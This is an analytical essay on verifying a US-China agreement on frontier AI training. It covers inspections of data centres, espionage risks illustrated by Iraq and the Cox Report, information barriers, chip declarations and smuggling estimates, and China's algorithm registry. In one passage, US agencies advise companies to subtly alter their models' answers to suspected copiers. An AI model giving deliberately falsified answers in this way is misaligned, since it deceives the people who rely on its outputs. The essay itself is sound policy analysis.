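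Chinese officials would have good reasons to doubt the reports. Asia Society calls CAISI's assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized". In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the executive order. If the White House can decide what CAISI publishes, Beijing will assume that the White House can also decide what CAISI tells China. The National Security Agency would be even less convincing because it spies on China and judges models by a test that China cannot see.

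The reports' usefulness would depend on who is cheating. CAISI has every reason to look for a training run that a company hides from its own government, and China benefits from that search. But if the government itself has approved the hidden run, CAISI would have to expose its own superiors. A domestic inspector therefore offers little protection against secret government programmes, and China needs that protection at least as much as it needs protection against rogue companies.

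The United States rejected this kind of arrangement in the dispute over Chinese auditors, when it insisted on sending its own inspectors. An American negotiator would struggle to argue that China should accept CAISI's assurances when Congress would not accept those of Chinese regulators.

In the compromise that ended that dispute, the Americans chose the audits and Chinese officials passed on the papers. The two governments could adapt this arrangement for AI. China would choose a declared American site and a date at short notice. CAISI would take the measurements, and Chinese observers would check that it used the agreed instruments in the agreed way. The United States would have the same rights in China. The host could not prepare one compliant building for display, and more people would have to cooperate to produce a false report. Each government could also compare the findings with satellite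 images and, for American sites, with what companies disclose under state laws.

This would still give China less than the Soviet Union had in Magna, Utah. Soviet inspectors there took the measurements themselves, and American escorts confirmed them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for the same.

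## What rival inspectors could learn, and how a host can limit it

Chinese inspectors would have to enter an American data centre to take their own measurements, and they would almost certainly work for the Chinese government. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 checking mechanisms in 31 agreements. Of the 61 in two-party agreements, 58 relied on the parties' own inspectors. Agreements with many members more often used a treaty body or an outside organisation.

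A host should assume that anything a visitor learns will reach an intelligence service. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a technical design for monitoring data centres, assumes that the host and the inspecting state are adversaries with the most advanced hackers in the world. The monitoring has to make serious cheating risky without making the site less secure.

An inspector could harm the host by taking home knowledge from what they observe, by stealing something such as model weights, or by tampering with a machine or leaving a device behind. The harm from tampering may continue for years after the visit. Theft and tampering generally require access to a machine, which guards can prevent. Observation is harder to prevent because inspectors need to observe to do their job.

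American companies worry mostly about exposing their methods and model weights, while the Chinese government has more reason to hide how few chips its laboratories have and where those chips came from.

### At a data centre

Outsiders can estimate the size of a large cluster from satellite pictures of its power and cooling equipment. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 35,000 chips in the illustrative run need about 49 megawatts, and the pictures would suggest roughly that figure. But 49 megawatts could also supply 24,500 chips that use two kilowatts each. An inspector inside could find out which chips the cluster has, and how many, by reading the labels and counting.

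In China, the chips' serial numbers might be more sensitive than the chip count, because they can help investigators trace who first bought a restricted chip and so how it reached the country. American officials could use that information to close the route.

The cables between the racks indicate how many chips can work together on one training run. The inspecting state has good reason to ask about them, since it would be hard to train a single model on 35,000 chips split into ten separate groups. But a network that keeps so many chips busy is also valuable engineering, and a competitor would learn from seeing it.

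Power meters and control-room screens show how hard the chips are working, and perhaps who is using them. Training often produces a steady load for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day, so after several visits an inspector might work out when a developer trains its models. Daley adds that an inspector could learn which sites support national security work.

Inspectors see more when an agreement requires more certainty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail without directly observing the customer's code or data.

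Inspectors also see the guards, cameras and locked doors, learn where the power and data cables enter, and meet the people who hold the keys. A thief could use this knowledge, and someone planning sabotage or an air strike could use it in a crisis. The building's address is probably public, but the location of its most important room may not be.

### At a developer's offices

The reference agreement gives inspectors little reason to visit a developer's offices, because training runs take place in data centres. Inspectors checking an agreement that restricted research would also have to examine people and code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the paper explores more than 20 options,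 including international search warrants and reviews of training code.

A laboratory's code would reveal its methods, and its records would show which ideas had failed. Suppose a team spent a year testing ten ideas and one worked. A competitor who learned which one could skip the other nine. Some documents might also explain how a model's safeguards work, which would help anyone trying to get around them.

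Interviews with staff would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. It could learn who understands an important system, who feels underpaid and who is about to leave. The service might approach them months later in another country, or disguise the approach as an ordinary job offer.

MIRI's summary favours automated reviews that call in a person only when necessary. The host can erase a program that has examined the code, but not a visiting engineer's memory. The host would still have to make sure that the program reported only what the two governments had agreed.

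### Iraq and the weapons laboratories

American intelligence used international inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments, above all the United States, for experts, equipment and intelligence.

In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used the UN's monitoring system in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years. Technicians who installed relay stations for the UN's cameras had hidden antennas in them to intercept military communications. According to the Post, UNSCOM, the UN inspection agency, did not know, and the intercepted traffic had no direct bearing on its work.

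American and British forces had bombed Iraq for four days the previous December. Their targets included security organisations that UNSCOM had investigated for hiding weapons, so Iraqi officials had grounds to suspect that the attackers had used the inspections to choose targets. The fear that a rival will exploit what its inspectors see is central to Coe and Vaynman's model.

But Iraq had lost a war and had no right to inspect anything in the United States, so Washington risked little by abusing its access. Under a reciprocal agreement, hiding an American device in Hangzhou would encourage China to hide one in Virginia. The revelations also didn't end the inspections, because Iraq had obstructed them for years and had stopped cooperating before the Post's report.

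When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it wanted the new inspectors to be UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. Hans Blix, who led the new body, insisted that intelligence flow from governments to inspectors and not back again. Similarly, under *Article X* of the draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, governments would pass intelligence to a division of the inspectorate, which would have to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. A duty of confidentiality would not have stopped the technicians in Iraq, because they were secretly working for someone else.

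Technical contacts between the United States and China have ended in accusations of spying before. In the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with Chinese counterparts on arms control verification and on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. In Beijing in 1998, they demonstrated a system for protecting such material. The programme ended amid the scandal over the Cox Report of May 1999. In that report, a committee of the House of Representatives accused China of stealing design information on advanced American warheads and warned that it used scientific visits to collect secrets.

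A more cautious American intelligence assessment from April 1999 found that espionage had probably accelerated China's weapons programme, but it could not determine how much spying had contributed compared with scientific contacts, publications and China's own research. Scholars at Stanford later disputed much of the Cox Report. The episode is weak evidence that the exchanges themselves leaked warhead secrets, but stronger evidence that joint work on verification may not survive a spying scandal, even one that began outside that work.

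### Protecting a site during a visit

A host can screen inspectors before a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate sends each member state a list of inspectors, and the state has 30 days to refuse any of them in writing. Once notified of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team, so it cannot use objections to delay a visit while it hides something. Refusing inspectors can keep out a known spy, but it does little to stop a government from questioning an honest engineer when she gets home.

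When the inspectors arrive, the host can examine their equipment and keep out any phones or computers they do not need. Escorts then keep the inspectors on an agreed route and away from the machines. But if the host alone chooses the route, it can prepare that part of the building and hide a violation elsewhere.

The convention suggests a compromise in which inspectors choose a limited number of rooms. Suppose five of a site's 100 rooms contain something prohibited. Inspectors who choose ten rooms at random have about a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. Three visits, each with a new random choice, would raise this to about 80 per cent if nobody moved the evidence, but by then the inspectors might have seen almost a third of the site.

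A host can cover sensitive items that inspectors have to walk past. Under START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' exact shape. A host that restricts access under the Chemical Weapons Convention must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. In a data centre, staff could put panels over the network cables and hide customers' names. The inspectors could still count the racks and ask to open a few.

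Inspectors can sometimes use an instrument instead of examining a weapon closely. The INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the radiation detectors that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons the missiles gave off, so inspectors did not have to open them.

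The host may fear that the instrument secretly records or transmits, while the inspecting state may fear that the host has rigged it. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical copies, from which the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

Modern chips make this difficult because a hidden change in a circuit is very hard to find. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, even after decades of arms control talks, because each worried that the other's spies would compromise it. Researchers at Princeton tried to avoid the problem by building a warhead-measuring device with a 1970s processor of the kind used in the Apple II, since it was unlikely that anyone had sabotaged the chip decades earlier for a purpose that did not yet exist.

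In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American company Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese engineers would presumably want to take apart several copies of an American monitoring device before letting anyone connect one.

### Devices that show only yes or no

Nuclear warheads are the most extreme case of an object that inspectors must verify without examining it. Inspectors have to confirm that the object is a weapon without learning which materials it contains or how much. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), these details are military secrets, and many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing them.

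Open measurement can reveal a lot. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The publications that followed included theoretical models of a simplified warhead. The paper describes these publications as probably the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built.

An *information barrier* is a sealed system between the sensor and the inspector. American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container, and a computer behind the barrier compared the reading with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspectors saw only a green or red light.

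The light is useful only if the host can confirm that no other information gets out and the inspecting state can confirm that the light reflects a real measurement of the real object. Engineers have not fully solved this problem, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes direct verification of warheads as a long-standing challenge.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps on the data centre's network that feed a separate auditing environment, which produces a disclosure for the other side. Controlling how information moves is meant to remove the need for a chip that both governments trust.

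### Filterability and repeated questions

Daley argues that a host's security should not depend on trusting the inspectors. It should be technically possible to separate the answer about compliance from everything else the monitoring could reveal, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this requirement *filterability*.

The size of a training run shows how this might work. To calculate it exactly, an inspector needs to know how efficiently the developer uses its chips, which is a trade secret. A developer that raised its chips from 40 to 50 per cent of their maximum speed could finish a 100-day run in 80 days. But the inspector could assume that every chip ran at full speed. If the maximum is 10¹⁵ operations a second, 35,000 chips running for 100 days could perform at most

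35,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The illustrative run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were 5 × 10²⁶, the ceiling would be enough to show that the run stayed below it, and the developer's efficiency would stay secret. With a threshold of 2 × 10²⁶, the ceiling would not be enough, and the host would have to reveal more or find another way to show that the run complied.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector may vary the question. Suppose a run could be any size from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the inspector may ask ten times whether it exceeded a threshold, choosing a new threshold each time. By halving the possible range on a logarithmic scale with each question, the inspector could find the size to within about 0.7 per cent. An agreement can prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance.

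Fixed questions still reveal information over time. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks' lending models, caps the leak by counting one bit for each yes-or-no answer. Ten checks every quarter would reveal at most 40 bits a year, far too few to reconstruct a model. But the count doesn't measure how useful the bits are. A weekly answer on whether a cluster did large-scale training adds up to only 52 bits a year, yet those answers would show when the developer was training.

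Less frequent reports would reveal less about when the host trains its models, but they would give inspectors less warning. If a 100-day training run began just after a quarterly report, the next report would come about ten days before the run finished.

Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, but wants the technical body to measure leaks like these, including what a rival could learn by combining the answers with other information. For example, analysts could try to guess a secret, such as a laboratory's training schedule, with and without the compliance data. The difference in accuracy would indicate how much the data leaked. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage on six limited tasks, but a hostile intelligence service could also draw on hacked emails, hiring patterns and satellite images.

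### What visits add to existing espionage

The largest recent accusation of copying concerns *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers and can be done without a visit. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using intermediaries to evade regional restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

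The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique. Some of their dates are hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. By then, the first versions of both DeepSeek models were public.

China called the accusation "groundless". It attributed its progress to technological self-reliance and accused Washington of smearing Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the two governments still agreed later that month to continue their AI talks. Inviting inspectors would be harder to defend than talks, because an American official would have to explain why people from a country accused of copying American models should enter the buildings where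 those models are trained. The agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, so a Chinese tester might wonder whether an American model's answers were genuine.

A rival can already pursue most of what an inspector might want by hacking, bribing or hiring. This comparison is rough and assumes that escorts keep inspectors away from the machines. IFP recommends common security guidelines against the theft of model weights whether or not foreign inspectors come.

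| What a rival wants | How it could get it without a visit | What a visit would add |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to train its own models on | Remote use of the model | Nothing |
| Model weights | Hacking or a bribed employee | Little |
| Training methods | Hiring, hacking and publications | Little at a data centre, much more at an office |
| Number and type of chips | Satellite images, sales records and spies | A more exact count, and in China perhaps evidence of supply routes |
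| Training schedule | Hacking or informants | Little from one visit, more from repeated ones |
| Security layout | Building plans or informants | A direct view of guards, doors and important rooms |
| People to recruit | Conferences and professional networks | Introductions to staff with access |
| A chance to tamper | Suppliers or hacking | Physical presence, and perhaps a lawful reason to install equipment |

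On this comparison, an occasional escorted visit to a data centre adds only modestly to the danger for an American company. China would risk more, because inspectors could learn the chip count and the serial numbers. Visits to developers' offices would be much riskier for both countries, and the reference agreement does not require them.

Hosts need to be more cautious about permanent equipment than about visiting inspectors. Escorts can watch a visitor for a day, but a compromised device could operate for years, as the antennas in Iraq did. The host should be able to inspect any such device and control all its outside connections.

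If secrets leaked after the visits began, politicians in either country would probably blame the inspectors. The host and the visitors could sign a joint record of who came, where they went and what readings their instruments gave. Investigators could then check the accusation against that record before it ended the agreement.

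## Declaring chips and training runs

The reference agreement requires a list of large training runs, but that list means little without a count of the chips that could have carried them out. Each country would therefore also have to declare its chips, and that declaration is much harder to check.

### What a declaration would contain

A useful declaration would have at least these entries:

- the types of AI chip in the country and the number of each
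- the sites that hold them, and which sites share a network and could train one model together
- the owner and main users of each site
- the maximum power supply at each site
- chips received, moved and scrapped since the last declaration
- planned runs above the threshold, with the start date, the site and an upper limit on compute

A declaration has to give chip types because no single total describes what a stock of chips can do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Analysts often convert such numbers into *H100-equivalents* by weighting each chip by its peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, the 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000 H100s, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at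 running finished models.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a similar example from Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing. In the year to mid-2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew by a factor of 2.6 when measured in peak operations, but by a factor of 4.6 when measured by its capacity to run AI agents. Peak operations are the better unit for an agreement about training, but each government could convert between units itself if it had a list of chip types.

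Naming users as well as owners matters because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. A Chinese company, for example, may rent Nvidia chips from an operator in Malaysia. If each government declared only the chips on its own territory, neither the American nor the Chinese list would include those chips.

A declaration also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a country's stock grows at that rate, about a fifth of it is less than three months old, and a declaration that was complete when made would omit 5 per cent of the stock after about 20 days. A government would have to report deliveries as they arrived.

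### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true and *complete* if nothing is missing. Inspectors can test correctness by sampling. Suppose a host declares 35,000 chips in one building, eight to a server. Inspectors pick servers at random, open them and compare the chips with the list. If 5 per cent of the servers are empty or wrongly described, opening 59 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.8 per cent are wrong, inspectors need to open about 370 for the same chance. The total number of servers in the building hardly changes these sample sizes.

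MIRI thinks that inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately with current technology, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would add security cameras to make sure declared chips stay where the inspectors counted them.

Opening servers will never reveal an undeclared building, so to test completeness the inspecting state needs its own estimate of the total. It can build one from a simple balance:

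expected stock = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

If the records imply one million chips and the host declares 950,000, it has to account for the other 50,000. It may say they broke, so inspectors should be able to see the broken chips. A more careful cheat would declare the full million, move 50,000 to a secret site and leave empty servers behind. The total would then match the records, but inspecting a sample of servers would probably expose the move.

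It is also hard to confirm that the list of runs is complete. One million chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Ten declared runs of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations each would use less than a tenth of that. The rest might go to customers, experiments or undeclared runs, and telling these apart requires some way to monitor what the chips are doing.

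### Checking the total

Factory and sales records are the best starting point because few companies make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through this supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They add that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so even fairly small sites may need monitoring.

American officials already have information about some of China's chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed licensed sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to one million chips. Officials have less information about Chinese factories, though ChinaTalk expects some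 Chinese chip companies to disclose more when they list their shares.

China would depend on American companies for most records of America's AI chips and might not believe those records. But it could compare a US declaration with what the companies tell their investors. For example, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. A company that falsified such figures to help its government would risk being sued by its shareholders.

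Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal discrepancies in the trade they report. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. At the average price in a large American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 AI chips, but customs officers record servers by value, and some of these may have been ordinary servers.

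Power use gives a rougher check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus cluster needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 50,000 extra chips at a declared site would draw another 75 megawatts, which a meter would register. Satellites would probably also pick up a new site of that size. A site with 8,000 chips would need only 12 megawatts, and a government could put it inside an ordinary factory.

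Comparing a company's chip imports with an inventory of its sites can reveal a discrepancy, as it did for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, and Epoch says it is possible that none of them reached China.

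### How many chips could stay hidden

Suppose a country declares one million chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In training they reach 40 per cent of that speed. If the declaration is 5 per cent too low, 50,000 chips are missing from it, and they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 58 days

The run would take a full year only if the hidden stock stayed below about 8,000 chips, or 0.8 per cent of the declared million. That limit depends on the speed of the chips and the size of the run. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the table includes chips of that speed.

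| Run | Chip speed | Time with 50,000 hidden chips | Most hidden chips if the run must take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Original | 58 days | 7,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 times faster | 23 days | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Original | 579 days | 79,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.5 times faster | 232 days | 32,000 |

The same error in counting chips becomes more dangerous as chips get faster. Negotiators could reduce the danger by raising the threshold as frontier runs grow, which would be reasonable if each government mainly feared falling behind. A higher threshold would not help much if they feared a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed to train a model with that ability.

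The country with more chips has to count them more precisely. Epoch's estimates from the past year suggest that the United States has around 14 million H100-equivalents. A 5 per cent error would hide 720,000 of them, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in four days. The limit of 8,000 chips would be 0.06 per cent of that stock, and no realistic inventory is that accurate.

These figures are a worst case, because the hidden chips would need fast connections, a large power supply and skilled staff, and would train less efficiently if scattered over many small sites. Still, counting chips will probably never rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A count accurate to within 5 per cent would limit secret training to about 10²⁸ FLOP a year in the United States and, if China has about two million H100-equivalents on its territory, to about 10²⁷ there.

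### What outsiders know about real stocks

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent of the computing power in a set of 500 large clusters in 2025. The two studies measured different things, so the lower figure for China is not good evidence that its share fell.

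In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up every source of Chinese computing power it could find. It gave the figures in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges.

| Source | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
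| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague independently worked backwards from the computing needs of Chinese models and reached almost the same total, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

A reader's comment under the article links to a Chinese government speech that apparently put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. If it counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals only about 800,000 H100s. The two governments would have to agree on a unit before either could accuse the other of undercounting.

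Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Feith's analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress range of 62,000 to 160,000 chips in 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. The same source puts American production at 6.89 million. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia alone this year. Both forecasts put Huawei far behind, but the Institute for Progress range spans 98,000 fast chips, more than 12 times the limit in the worked example. It is also unclear how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

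Estimates of smuggling vary even more. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch estimates that they brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch drew on court cases and press reports, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected. On that assumption, for every 100,000 diverted chips detected, the true number could be from 125,000 to a million. Epoch also estimated sales on the Chinese grey market, and the result overlapped with the first estimate but was just as uncertain.

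### Rented chips and the rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power abroad, much of it in the Malaysian state of Johor. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a US agency was still trying to determine how much they rent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* now puts it at about a fifth of China's total supply. It makes up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

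The Commerce Department restricted this trade on 16 November, in a rule that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk puts the limit at about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures are consistent because those chips are more than twice as fast as H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

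The rule would also produce records that help check a declaration. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and keep evidence of its checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company would have to spread 8,000 H100s over about 11 unlinked data centres to rent them without a licence. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, except for buyers headquartered in the United States, which must report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

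The rule has several gaps. ChinaTalk notes that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, and that it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. Operators could claim that exemption for other computing. ChinaTalk also says it is unclear whether the department will enforce the rule. Only the US government would receive the records, so the two countries could use them jointly only if the United States agreed to share them.

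China's Foreign Ministry objected that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security" and had broken earlier understandings between the two countries. The rule also gives Beijing a new reason not to declare rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. If China declared what its companies had rented since 2023, the declaration might give American prosecutors a list of suppliers to investigate.

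### Why each government would hesitate

According to ChinaTalk's April figures, smuggled and rented chips provide about half of China's computing power, and Chinese-made chips about a third. An honest declaration would show how far China is from self-reliance and could embarrass particular institutions. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Chinese government records and other data to trace at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defence industry.

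The date of the count matters too, because a Chinese government that expected to narrow the American lead in installed computing power would rather declare later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that strict enforcement could increase that lead from six times China's supply to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be from three to 17 times, depending on US policy and how quickly China expands chip production.

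The United States could promise not to use the declaration to enforce export controls, but Congress would have trouble accepting an amnesty for hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. China could reveal less by giving the United States an encrypted list of serial numbers that China could not later alter, then decrypting only the entries that inspectors chose. In the sampling example, that would expose 59 servers instead of all 4,375, though China would still have to reveal the total.

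An American declaration would mostly describe a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public estimates already cover much of this information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and running models. Companies would have more to lose from disclosing exact figures for each site and giving advance notice of their training runs.

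Classified military work would be harder to include. If Washington left it out, China would have to treat the omitted chips as hidden. The two governments could instead allow each other a small number of chips at undisclosed addresses. An allowance of 20,000 chips would be enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in 145 days. Cutting it to 5,000 would lengthen the run to 19 months, but neither military is likely to be satisfied with so few.

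### A trial exchange

The two governments could start with information that would not reveal smuggling. Nvidia sold H20s to China legally until April 2025. China would report how many H20s remain in use, in which provinces, and what happened to the rest, and the US government could check this against Nvidia's sales records, which it can obtain. The United States would give the same details for a chip of similar importance at American companies, and China would compare them with investor reports. If the figures agreed within a few per cent, that would show that both countries can produce an accurate inventory. In the same exchange, each could declare the dates, site and total compute of one past training run for a model already on sale.

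A more revealing trial would cover one data centre in Johor with a Chinese tenant. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's records should match those of the American supplier and the Chinese tenant. The United States would have to promise in writing not to punish anyone for what the trial revealed about that site, and offer an American company's data centre abroad for the same kind of trial.

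If Washington refused to make that promise, Chinese reluctance would be weak evidence that Beijing opposes declarations in principle. If Washington made the promise and China would still discuss only H20s, the declarations would cover the chips that American officials can already count from sales records and omit those they know least about.

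## China's algorithm registry and model filings as a source of declarations

China already requires companies to report on their consumer AI products, so it would have less to set up before making declarations to the United States. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it normally has to describe the model and its training data to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and let officials test it. The CAC runs an algorithm registry under rules from 2022 and a separate filing procedure for generative AI under rules from 2023. It uses both largely to control what reaches the public, so they hold only part of the information the reference agreement would need.

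### The algorithm registry

The registry is based on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates content for internet users in mainland China, or that makes decisions such as which driver gets a job. Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file. A 2023 rule on synthetic media extended the duty to suppliers of the underlying technology. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), this means a company that only supplies such a service with its model or algorithm must also file.

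A company must file within ten working days of starting the service. It registers itself first and then the algorithm. It submits a signed undertaking, a description of how it manages algorithm security internally, a self-assessment report and a text for publication, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The authorities have 30 working days to accept or reject the filing, and the company must report any later change within ten working days, according to Asia Growth Partners' *algorithmic recommendation provisions*.

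Public entries briefly describe an algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it and why. The self-assessment report is not among the items for publication. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025), a Chinese legal critique, finds that the rules do not make clear what a filing must contain and provide no proper mechanism for disclosure. For an agreement on training runs, the registry is useful mainly as a list of companies and products, because its entries describe what algorithms do after launch and rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

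### The filing of generative AI services

The CAC learns much more from the newer system. The system's legal basis is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The draft had required every provider to complete an assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The authorities have since made the requirement a separate procedure that companies complete before launch.

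The Guangzhou guide lists what the company hands over:

- a description of the company, the service and how the algorithm works
- information on the training data, and the rules for labelling it
- a security assessment report
- the keywords that the service blocks, and a set of test questions
- the user agreement and the privacy policy
- access to the programming interface, and test accounts with and without the company's added content filter

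The provincial office of the CAC reviews the documents and tests the service. If the model fails, the company changes it or rewrites the documents and applies again. The national office then does its own document and technical review and issues a filing number if it is satisfied.

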